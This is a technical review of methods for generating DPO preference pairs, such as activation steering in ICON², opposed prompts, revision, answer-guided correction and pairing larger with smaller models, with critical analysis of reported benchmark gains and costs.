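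### Step 3: steering the two responses

The model then writes the two responses to each instruction. At each controlled layer and for every token, the activation z becomes

z + 0.1u for the chosen response

z − 0.05u for the rejected response

Here u is the direction for that layer and the instruction's assigned criterion. Steering would therefore push one answer to the question about the phone towards honesty and the other away from it. Choosing among four criteria partly answers the objection that a fixed vector steers all inputs the same way.

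Chen and colleagues steer at layers 10 to 20 in both main models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. In later tests on two Qwen2.5 models, they steered at layers 12 to 24 of the 36-layer model and layers 16 to 32 of the 48-layer model, roughly the middle third of each. They reason that early layers do not yet represent the whole text well, while the last layers are more specific to the task.

To see the arithmetic, suppose an activation is z = (1, 2) and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, which is the quantity that step 2 averages over layers. The two steered activations are

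(1, 2) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.06, 2.08)

(1, 2) − 0.05 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.97, 1.96)

The altered vectors' dot products with u are 2.3 for the chosen response, up by 0.1, and 2.15 for the rejected one, down by 0.05. The next layer starts from the altered vector and adds its own u. Because each layer of these models adds its output to the vector it receives, the earlier changes carry forward and can build up from layer 10 to layer 20.

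In this example, u has length 1 and z has length about 2.2, so the push of 0.1 towards the chosen response is about 4.5% of the activation's length. Chen and colleagues do not state how they scale u in ICON², so the proportion there is unknown. PCA software usually returns vectors of length 1, but real activations can be far longer than 2.2. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured an average length of about 900 at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. A push of 0.1 would be about 0.01% of that length. Vitenko instead sets the strength relative to the activation's length, and for that model used a push as long as the activation.

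Activation lengths vary a lot between models, so this comparison does not prove that ICON² uses a longer u. Still, it suggests that anyone replicating the work would first have to find out the scale.

The method also depends on a reward model, although less than sampling does. Chen and colleagues used one to score trial responses and choose the steering strengths. They found that 100 instructions per setting were enough to pick the same values, in under one GPU hour. The reward model is not used to label individual pairs. At the chosen strengths, it scored the positively steered response above the negatively steered one for 93.5% of instructions. By that measure, about one pair in 15 has its labels reversed, and ICON² has no step for removing such pairs. A developer could add one by scoring every pair. This would still require only two generations per prompt, but it would bring back the reward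 model scoring that steering was supposed to replace.

The model is then trained on this data for one epoch of ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. The steering vectors are used only to write the data, so the trained model runs without them. Chen and colleagues report that this model outperforms one trained on the best and worst of five samples, and that its data took a little over half as much compute to generate.

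Steering requires access to the model's activations while it writes. For this reason, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses smaller open models to generate its responses. Developers who are training their own model have this access, but they cannot steer a stronger commercial model through an interface that returns only text.

### Whether the directions track human preference

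Chen and colleagues tested how much the directions depend on the instructions used to extract them. They compared directions from other data with a baseline from the full Alpaca dataset, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Source of the instructions | Mean similarity to baseline | Lowest at any controlled layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from Alpaca | 0.9987 | 0.9981 |
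| 10,000 from Alpaca | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |
| ShareGPT | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| UltraChat | 0.9998 | 0.9997 |

Even the lowest value corresponds to an angle of only about 3.5 degrees. Two random directions in Llama-3-8B's activation space, which has 4,096 dimensions, typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The difference also had little effect on training. With 20,000 pairs, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.9% using directions from 1,000 instructions and 18.0% using those from the full dataset.

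About a thousand instructions are therefore enough. The result also suggests that centring did not remove the shared shift. If it had, what remained would be variation between instructions, which would probably change more from one dataset to another.

The test does not show that the directions represent human preference. The system prompts were the same every time, and a direction from "You are a formal assistant" and "You are an informal assistant" might well be just as stable. Rewording the prompts and checking whether the direction stays similar would be more informative, as would checking whether projections onto u agree with human judgements of real responses. The reward-model scores are better evidence than the similarities, because steering changes the responses in a way that at least one reward model rates as better. But a reward model is the same kind of proxy for human preference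 that sampling relies on.

A further statistical test adds almost nothing. For each dimension of the vectors, Chen and colleagues compared the values across the controlled layers under two datasets. The smallest p-value was 0.174, which they take as evidence of robustness. But thousands of independent tests would normally produce many p-values below 0.05 by chance. The minimum of 0.174 mainly reflects that the values under the two datasets are nearly identical, which the cosine similarities had already established.

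Vitenko gives an example of a stable direction that fails to separate good from bad. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, and VERS steers them away from this to save tokens. Vitenko built one direction only from checks that left a correct answer unchanged, hoping to spare the useful ones. Its cosine similarity to a direction built from checks that corrected a wrong answer was 0.98 to 0.99, so it seems to represent checking in general. Steering with the original version lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. An "honesty" direction could likewise represent something broader, such as playing the part of a well-behaved assistant.

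The same experiments give some support for steering in both directions with one vector, as ICON² does by using −u for the rejected response. Reversing the anti-checking direction at a quarter of the usual strength raised the number of checking paragraphs per response from 28.7 to 53.2. Reversing it at full strength broke the model, and 55% of responses hit the length limit. Vitenko also built a separate direction meant to add doubt, but it had no clear effect on the number of checks at any strength, so naming a direction after a trait evidently doesn't ensure that it controls that trait.

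### Other uses of steering in preference training

Few other methods seem to use steering to write preference pairs. Vitenko comes closest, with a controlled comparison of pairs built from steered and unsteered text. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning traces (the working before an answer) for 6,268 mathematics questions, once normally and once with steering that shortened them. Vitenko then trained copies of the model, either by imitating the shortest correct traces or with DPO on 2,477 pairs. The table compares these copies, run without steering, with the original model on 1,000 new questions.

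| Training | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, ordinary traces | 0.2% | −0.52 |
| Imitation, steered traces | 33.2% | −0.85 |
| DPO, ordinary traces | 8.5% | −0.12 |
| DPO, steered traces | 9.7% | −0.40 |

Steered text made a large difference to imitation but almost none to DPO, and the same was true for a smaller model. This may be because steering shortened both traces in a pair, so most of its effect cancelled out. ICON² steers the two responses in opposite directions, so steering creates the difference between them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well ICON² works, and it covers only mathematics, one family of models and one training run per condition. It does show that text is not more useful for DPO just because a steered model wrote it.

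Other researchers steer models to write training examples that are not preference pairs. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses steering to generate text in low-resource languages, and *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses it to generate examples for safety classifiers.

Several methods do the reverse and learn a steering vector from existing preference pairs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses one of them, Bidirectional Preference Optimization (BiPO), to make a model more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. BiPO adapts the DPO loss to train a vector v instead of the model's weights. Each training step multiplies v by +1 or −1 at random, so that adding v comes to favour the target response and subtracting it comes to favour the opposite response. *Towards Steering without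 Sacrifice* (2026) describes reference-free preference steering (RePS), which also trains for both directions. Adding the vector should favour a response that contains some concept over a neutral one, and suppressing the concept should favour the neutral response.

Unlike the prompts in ICON², a vector of this kind can be learned from labelled preferences. A developer with a few thousand human-labelled pairs could in principle learn v from them, then use it to steer the model to write many more. Whether this would work better than training directly on the human pairs is an open question.

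*Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (2024) computes a steering adjustment for each input instead of relying on one fixed vector. The model first writes an ordinary response and then evaluates it against a short added text, such as one about being happier. The gradient of that evaluation shows how to change the activations to improve it. The method adds the gradient to the activations, samples a new response, and repeats. Because each response takes several generations, using this method to make preference pairs would give up steering's main compute savings.

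With models that take both images and text, researchers have mostly used steering to improve answers directly. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, changes activations during use to reduce hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the image. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (2025) is closer to ICON². It aims to defend such models against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safety training. It steers the model as it writes responses during preference optimisation, and a reward then guides the training. This differs from writing a fixed set of opposed pairs in advance, where the sign of the steering decides the label.

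Preference pairs for these models usually come from ranking, from models of different sizes or from distorted images, according to the survey in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025). *HII-DPO* (2026) has the target model write both responses, as ICON² does, but uses images chosen to induce hallucination. The two responses in each pair share an opening and diverge at a single sentence, which is accurate in the chosen response and mentions a nonexistent object in the rejected one. ICON² steers from the first token, so its two responses can differ throughout. Steering could produce pairs like those in *HII-DPO* if it began partway through a response.

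## The case for creating the contrast with prompts, revisions or unequal models

ICON² derives its steering directions from opposing system prompts. A developer could skip the directions and have the model write one response under each prompt, an option Chen and colleagues also tested. Each pair would still take two generations, but any software that runs the model could produce it, and the developer would not have to choose layers or steering strengths. Methods that use revisions or unequal models also need neither access to activations nor a large pool of samples. All these methods instead require anything from a sentence of instructions to a stronger model or a known correct answer.

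### Opposed prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues published an early example, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), in 2023. As Xiang, Yu and colleagues explain in *Self-Steering Optimization* (2024), it prompts a model for an "inoffensive response" and an "offensive response" to the same request and labels the inoffensive one as better. Training uses the two responses with the original request, without the added instructions, so the model learns to give the better kind of answer without them.

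The bad prompt is the weak point, according to Xiang and colleagues, because it may produce responses that are far from on-policy, and DPO gains little by suppressing those. Their method, Self-Steering Optimization (SSO), tries to prevent such responses. Despite its name, it works through instructions, which they call principles, and does not change activations.

1. A language model writes a good and a bad principle for each request. For a request to arrange three similes in order, the good principle says to identify a shared characteristic and explain the ordering. The bad one says to ignore the task and give a vague, generic answer.
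2. The policy model writes three responses: y⁺ with the good principle as its system prompt, y⁻ with the bad one, and y⁰ with neither.
3. A copy of the policy model, called the data generator, trains on these responses for 8,000 requests.
4. The generator writes a new pair for each of about 60,000 requests, again under the two principles, and the policy model trains on those pairs with DPO.

The generator's training loss has two parts, each a DPO loss with a small term for imitating the preferred response:

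under the good principle, prefer y⁺ to y⁻

under the bad principle, prefer y⁰ to y⁺

The line for the good principle keeps the labels accurate, because it trains the generator to follow that principle more reliably. For the bad principle, the generator is trained to prefer y⁰, because Xiang and colleagues expected the more obvious choice, preferring y⁻ to y⁺, to produce unpredictable text. This teaches the generator to answer a bad principle roughly as the policy model answers with no principle. The rejected response is then close to on-policy, and the pair mostly contrasts the model's best behaviour with its ordinary behaviour. ICON² may get some of the same effect by steering half as strongly for the rejected response as for the chosen one.

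These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. UltraFeedback supplied annotated pairs written by other models.

| Model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback pairs | Opposed principles alone | SSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 20.6 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 20.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 36.5 |

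SSO did best with all four models. When Xiang and colleagues trained the generator to prefer y⁻ under the bad principle, the two fine-tuned models reached only 31.8% and 38.6%, which supports their choice of y⁰.

Two details weaken the comparison. The starting score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct looks like a copying error, because that score and the raw win rate (13.2%) both match those of the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B. Xiao and colleagues measured about 24% for the same Llama model, as did Sun and colleagues. If 24% is right, opposed principles alone gained nothing on that model and SSO gained one or two points. SSO's lead over annotated data also shrinks under a different loss. With identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reached 48.1% on UltraFeedback pairs and 51.4% on SSO pairs, and the choice of loss mattered more for this model than the source of the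 pairs. Qwen2-7B-Instruct did better with IPO on UltraFeedback pairs than on SSO pairs (30.9% against 28.4%).

SSO needs no tuning of steering strengths but adds a training run, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that its overhead is relatively high. They also describe it as working without external models, although a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the principles in the main experiments. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them instead, the result fell by one point for the fine-tuned Llama-3 and 4.4 points for the fine-tuned Qwen2.

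Sometimes only the chosen response needs a special prompt. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the safety data for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They wanted the model to prefer a refusal to its usual answer when a request was unsafe. They compared refusals from a curated collection written by people with refusals the model itself generated under a system prompt instructing it to refuse.

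Li and colleagues adopted the model's own refusals. The human-written ones had high perplexity, meaning the model gave them a low probability, and training towards them reportedly made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Li and colleagues give no figures for either effect. Their example also suggests another explanation for the excessive refusals. The request is for how to make a computer virus, and the human-written refusal is a stock apology that would fit any request, whereas the model's own refusal is about computer viruses. Raising the probability of a stock apology could easily make it more likely after harmless requests too.

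Creating the contrast with prompts probably takes less work and compute than any other way to make a pair, as it needs one sentence of instructions and two generations. It works only for behaviour that the model can already produce when told to.

### Revising a response

Instructing a model to be accurate in a system prompt will not enable it to solve a problem beyond its ability, and steering presumably has much the same limit. Revision can add information the model lacks, such as an example of a better answer or the correct result.

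In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the revising. Their method, SynPO, starts with 18,000 requests and the answers to them from GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. The policy model answers the same requests, and a copy of the initial model, called the "response improver", learns to turn each of those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. Another copy then writes 50,000 new requests from random keywords. The policy model drafts a response to each one, and the improver rewrites it.

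The improver's rewrite is the chosen response, and the rejected one comes from the initial model. In the first round, the initial model also writes the draft, so each pair consists of a draft and its rewrite. In later rounds, the improver rewrites drafts from a better model while the rejected responses still come from the initial one, which widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses. A scoring model filters out pairs with too small a difference. The initial model then trains again on all the pairs collected so far, using SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model.

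After four rounds, Mistral-7B had risen from 6.6% to 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama-3-8B from 5.4% to 32.1%. The same models reached only 11.6% and 14.2% after four rounds of sampling five responses and ranking them.

The large gap does not isolate the benefit of revision, because the improver had learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers and the ranking pipeline had not. AlpacaEval 2 also uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo for its reference answers, so a model can raise its score by learning to write in that style. The ranking baseline seems weak as well, since Xiao and colleagues got 16.6% from a single round with five samples, starting from a similar Llama-3-8B. The case for SynPO is therefore strongest for developers who have a modest number of excellent answers and want to use them to improve responses to many new requests. Steering requires neither those answers nor a new improver in each round.

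### Correcting failures when the answer is known

Mathematics problems usually come with an answer, which a model can use to correct its own mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACE, a method based on this idea.

1. Sample two solutions to a problem.
2. If both are right, drop the problem. If only one is right, pair it with the wrong one.
3. If both are wrong, show the model a wrong solution and the correct answer, and ask it to find the error and write a corrected solution.
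4. Delete the final answer from the correction and have the model complete it with greedy decoding. If it reaches the correct answer again, pair the correction with the wrong solution. Otherwise discard it.

The check in step 4 guards against rationalization. A model that already knows the answer can write steps that end with it but don't support it. Removing the answer tests whether the steps lead to it.

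PACE takes two or three generations per problem, not counting the check. Rao and colleagues compared it with a pipeline that samples N solutions and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| N = 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
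| N = 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| N = 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| N = 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

PACE roughly matched or beat taking 16 samples, in a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. But two samples without correction scored close to both methods. PACE led them by 0.5 to 0.9 points, with a reported spread of 0.2 to 0.7 points around each average. The table is therefore better evidence against taking many samples than for correcting failures. With Llama, corrections seem to have supplied few of the pairs, since PACE produced 6,197 and two samples alone produced 5,246.

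The result also doesn't hold for every model. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, answering without extended reasoning, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% at N = 2 to 36.3% at N = 16, while PACE reached 34.1%.

Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses for the poor returns from larger samples. An automatic check of only the final answer also passes solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. When human experts re-examined solutions that had passed, they found flaws in 28% of those for problems where two attempts had been enough to get both a passing and a failing solution. The share rose to 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. A larger N therefore adds mainly hard problems on which about half of the chosen responses are flawed.

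A careless correction has the same defect. Without the check in step 4, Llama's accuracy fell to 21.0%, below the 21.7% it reached with no corrections. When the model was given the correct answer but not its own failed attempt, accuracy fell to 18.0%.

The case for correction is stronger when the answer key contains errors. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers with "0" and trained for four rounds. PACE ended at 20.4%, sampling 16 solutions at 19.1%, and sampling two at 12.7%. With 16 attempts, the model produced a solution ending in the false "0" for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.9% for PACE.

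All of this depends on having an answer to check against, and Rao and colleagues tested PACE only on mathematical reasoning. Steering doesn't need such an answer, but it can't show the model where its solution went wrong.

### Reusing the failed response

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* that training on many correction pairs can teach a model to avoid a kind of response even where it is appropriate. Suppose a prompt asks for two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. The correction pair records that response only as a failure, although it would have been right for a user who wanted three.

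They began with 2,000 prompts whose requirements a program can check, and sampled three responses to each from Qwen3-4B. When a response met only some of the requirements, a stronger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave a hint and Qwen3-4B wrote a correction. This gave 1,443 ordinary pairs in which the correction met every requirement. If the failed response was otherwise sound, Gemini also wrote a new prompt that the response did satisfy, such as one asking for three bullet points. Under the new prompt, the failed response is chosen and the correction is rejected. After validation, 282 of these reversed pairs remained.

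Wang and colleagues then tested 146 new cases by comparing log-probability ratios. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked the two responses correctly under the new prompt only 6.8% of the time. Adding the reversed pairs raised this to 62.3%, and the ranking under the original prompt stayed correct in at least 99% of cases. Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs instead did not change the results, so the gain did not come from having more data.

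The effect on actual answers was smaller. On Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over three turns of conversation in eight languages, the model scored 77.8% before training, 76.4% after training on ordinary pairs and 79.2% with the reversed pairs added. On IFEval, a single-turn test, the reversed pairs gave an advantage of 2.9 points in the main run but only 1.0 averaged over three runs. The most striking difference was in average response length, which on one benchmark rose from 1,584 tokens to 5,920 with ordinary pairs but only to 2,565 with the reversed pairs added.

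A reversed pair contains the same two texts as an ordinary pair, with opposite labels. No property of the text alone can explain both labels, so the model has to consider the prompt. Steered pairs could in principle be reversed too, but a response steered towards being unhelpful will satisfy few prompts that anyone would write. The method also needs checkable requirements and a strong teacher, which Wang and colleagues called about 2,500 times.

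### Pairing a larger model with a smaller one

The simplest method is to have a larger model write the chosen response and a smaller one write the rejected response. Geng and colleagues tested it on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model. Its developers had built their preference data by having models of up to about 70 billion parameters answer 271,000 prompts and paying roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answering models and GPT-4o with two small models from the same family.

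The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 57.2 before preference training.

| Chosen responses from (own score) | Rejected responses from (own score) | Tülu-3-8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (57.5) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (55.5) | Llama-3.2-1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (45.8) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | | 63.0 |

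Data from the best pair of small models worked as well as the original data and took about 6% of the compute to generate. Tülu improved by two points even when the chosen responses came from a model that scored 11 points lower. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuning on only the chosen responses of weaker models lowered its average score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0.

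On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B gets 75.7% right and Llama-3.2-1B gets 44.4%. If their errors were independent, only the larger model would be right on about 42% of problems, and only the smaller one on about 11%. Always preferring the larger model's answer would therefore favour a correct answer over a wrong one nearly four times as often as the reverse. Tülu started at 76.0%, slightly above the larger model, and reached 81.5% after training on their pairs.

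Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which a model is a direction in space. The model's accuracy depends on the cosine similarity between its direction and the correct one. Suppose the student has a similarity of 0.6, the better teacher 0.4 and the worse teacher 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 63% and 56%. Training towards the better teacher and away from the worse one moves the student along the difference between their directions. For vectors of length one, that difference has a component of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 towards the correct direction, even though both teachers are worse than the student.

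The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors and do little harm if training stops early enough. Language models' errors may be less close to perpendicular, because the models learn from much of the same text and could share mistakes. Steering vectors rely on similar reasoning, since subtraction is supposed to cancel what the two sets of texts have in common.

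GPT-4o scored responses from seven Qwen2.5 models on a scale of 1 to 5, and the benefit of a larger average gap between the paired responses levelled off at about 0.55 points. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were so much better than Tülu's own that training against the weaker one also suppressed good behaviour. Model size was a fairly reliable label for quality, since GPT-4o scored the larger model's response higher in 80.5% of the pairs from the best-performing combination.

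Developers have since used the idea in a full-scale release. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes a dataset that combines pairs of this kind with pairs judged by a GPT model. The two sources improved different tasks, and the combination did better overall. For the judged pairs, using newer models to write the responses brought no improvement over the previous generation's data until the developers also made sure that the chosen and rejected responses were far apart in quality.

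Olmo 3's chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and its rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Qwen3-32B is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, however, so the release does not test weak data. It is better evidence that a wide, dependable gap is valuable than that neither response has to be excellent.

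*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) challenges the method of pairing responses from a larger and a smaller model. The study started with a preference dataset of responses from many models, labelled by an AI judge, and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the regenerated data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs of models. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than on the original data, and three scored lower than before training.

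Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as ability. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule based only on bullet points will pick the chosen response 70% of the time, however many pairs there are. With many models, the one that uses bullet points more often is sometimes on the rejected side.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who found that using Qwen2.5-3B's responses as chosen and Qwen2.5-1.5B's as rejected worked as well as the original preference data for OLMo-2-7B (55.0 against 54.8). The size of the trained model may partly explain the conflict. Some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-7B, come from models far stronger than a 1-billion-parameter student, and Geng and colleagues had already found that such pairs can do harm. But student size would not explain why Qwen3-4B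 over Qwen3-0.6B did poorly with students of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Curci and colleagues drew responses from more than two models, still labelling the larger model's response as better, and recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested. This method needs no judge and no access to activations, but the developer has to run several models instead of one.

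## Which method trains the better model, and at what cost

The most direct way to compare sources of preference pairs is to train copies of one model on each and test the results. Chen and colleagues did this for ICON², starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B and giving every copy one epoch of DPO with the same settings. They compared steering with four other sources of pairs:

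- UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs, which GPT-4 labelled.
- Ranking five samples, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM picking the best and worst.
- Self-rewarding, in which the policy model compares its own samples and labels them.
- Self-refinement, in which the model writes three responses and then an improved one. The improved response becomes the chosen one, and a random one of the three becomes the rejected one.

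The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, both in percent. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts. A judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the win rate is not adjusted for length.

| Source of pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 5.59 | 2.7 | 9.95 | 3.8 |
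| UltraFeedback | 12.68 | 9.5 | 16.26 | 11.2 |
| Ranking five samples | 16.52 | 13.9 | 17.24 | 15.3 |
| Self-rewarding | 16.02 | 13.5 | 16.46 | 14.7 |
| Self-refinement | 18.38 | 14.2 | 17.39 | 16.2 |
| ICON², "general" criterion only | 16.07 | 13.4 | 17.24 | 14.9 |
| ICON², other three criteria | 18.63 | 14.5 | 19.13 | 15.6 |
| ICON², all four criteria | 23.22 | 16.4 | 20.00 | 17.0 |

ICON² with all four criteria came first in every column. It also led the other sources on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that a judge grades out of 10. Averaged over the two turns, Llama-3-8B scored 7.07 with ICON², 6.83 with self-refinement and 6.48 with ranking. The headline gain of about 14 points on AlpacaEval 2 is an average over the two models, relative to no preference training. Ranking five samples gained about 9 points by the same measure.

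AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so some of these differences could be chance. The standard error of a win rate p on N prompts is at most about √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 1.5 points at 23.22% and 1.3 points at 16.52%. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a gap needs to be about 4 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Llama-3-8B's leads of 6.7 points over ranking and 4.8 over self-refinement are large enough, but Qwen2-7B's leads of 2.8 and 2.6 points are not. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a gap there needs to be about 4.5 points, and none of the leads over those two methods is that large. This estimate is rough because it ignores that both models answer the same prompts, which usually makes a difference more reliable, and that results vary between training runs, which makes it less reliable. Chen and colleagues report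 no repeated runs.

Steering along the "general" direction alone did no better than ranking five samples. It scored slightly lower on both benchmarks with Llama-3-8B. With Qwen2-7B, it tied on AlpacaEval 2 and scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard. ICON² leads only when it assigns each instruction to one of several criteria. Adding criteria also changes which 100,000 instructions pass the filter, because an instruction's score is its highest score on any criterion. The 7-point difference between the one-criterion and four-criterion versions for Llama-3-8B therefore combines the effects of better-matched steering and different instructions.

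### Steering or better instructions

The main comparison has the same problem, because Chen and colleagues don't state which instructions they used for ranking, self-rewarding and self-refinement. If those methods ran on an existing prompt collection, the table compares two complete pipelines, so we can't tell from it how much steering contributed.

A smaller experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took 20,000 instructions from each of four sources: UltraFeedback, ICON²'s own instructions, Self-Instruct (in which a model writes new instructions from a few examples), and Tülu 2 (a public collection). They selected the instructions either at random or with ICON²'s filter, made preference pairs by steering and by ranking five samples, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set of pairs. The results below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

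| Instructions | Steering | Ranking five samples | Lead of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, random | 11.1 | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| Self-Instruct, filtered | 11.6 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| UltraFeedback, random | 12.8 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| UltraFeedback, filtered | 13.9 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| Tülu 2, random | 15.7 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Tülu 2, filtered | 16.8 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| ICON², random | 17.1 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| ICON², filtered | 18.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |

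When both methods use the same instructions, steering leads by 0.8 to 2.9 points, about 2 on average. At these win rates, a gap must reach 3 to 3.6 points to exceed sampling error, and no single row does. But steering leads in all eight rows, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The rows share a base model, a judge and a set of test prompts, so they aren't fully independent, and together they are moderate evidence that steering has a small advantage.

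The choice of instructions matters more than the choice between steering and ranking. Going from random UltraFeedback instructions with ranking (10.4%) to filtered ICON² instructions with steering (18.0%) adds 7.6 points. Changing the instructions first adds 5.6 points, bringing ranking to 16.0%, and steering then adds the other 2.0. In the opposite order, steering adds 2.4 points and the instructions add 5.2. Either way, roughly 70% of the improvement comes from the instructions, which help just as much with ordinary sampling.

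How far this explains the 6.7-point lead in the main table depends on which instructions the ranking baseline used, which the paper doesn't state. The indirect evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues sampled five responses to UltraFeedback prompts and reached 16.6% with their own fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues report almost the same score for ranking, 16.52%, so their baseline may also have used UltraFeedback prompts. But the generation times in the cost table below suggest that ranking and steering answered about the same number of instructions. If ranking used ICON²'s instructions, then going from 20,000 to 98,000 pairs added only 0.5 points to ranking and 5.2 to steering. That would be a striking advantage for steering at scale, and one would expect the paper to discuss it.

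Chen and colleagues also tried two models of other sizes, with 10,000 instructions selected from 30,000. The figures are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of pairs | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking five samples | 10.19 | 20.87 |
| Self-rewarding | 10.43 | 21.86 |
| Self-refinement | 11.06 | 22.30 |
| ICON² | 11.43 | 22.61 |

ICON² comes first again, but its leads over self-refinement are 0.37 and 0.31 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Its leads over ranking (1.2 and 1.7 points) are close to those in the controlled experiment. The paper doesn't report either model's score before DPO, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

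There is another reason to discount the Llama-3-8B result. To study the effects of the controlled layers and steering strength, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on data from each setting and measured it on AlpacaEval 2, so they could see that the settings used in the main comparison did well on the test benchmark. They recommend choosing these settings by reward-model score and report that this picks the same values, but they describe no similar search for the baselines. Overall, an advantage of about two points over ranking five samples seems a much safer estimate than 6.7.

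### What the data cost

ICON²'s other claimed advantage is lower cost. Chen and colleagues give these figures for Llama-3-8B, which work out to $2.06 per GPU hour. The last column shows how much less ICON² costs than each alternative.

| Method | GPU hours for responses | GPU hours for labelling | Cost | Saving with ICON² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 123.8 | 15.6 | $287.2 | 48.1% |
| Ranking five samples | 123.8 | 7.2 | $269.9 | 44.8% |
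| Self-refinement | 75.4 | 26.3 | $209.5 | 28.8% |
| ICON² | 61.6 | 10.8 | $149.1 | – |

The abstract's "up to 48.1%" saving is relative to self-rewarding, which uses the most resources and is one of the weaker methods. The saving is 28.8% relative to self-refinement, the best baseline on both models.

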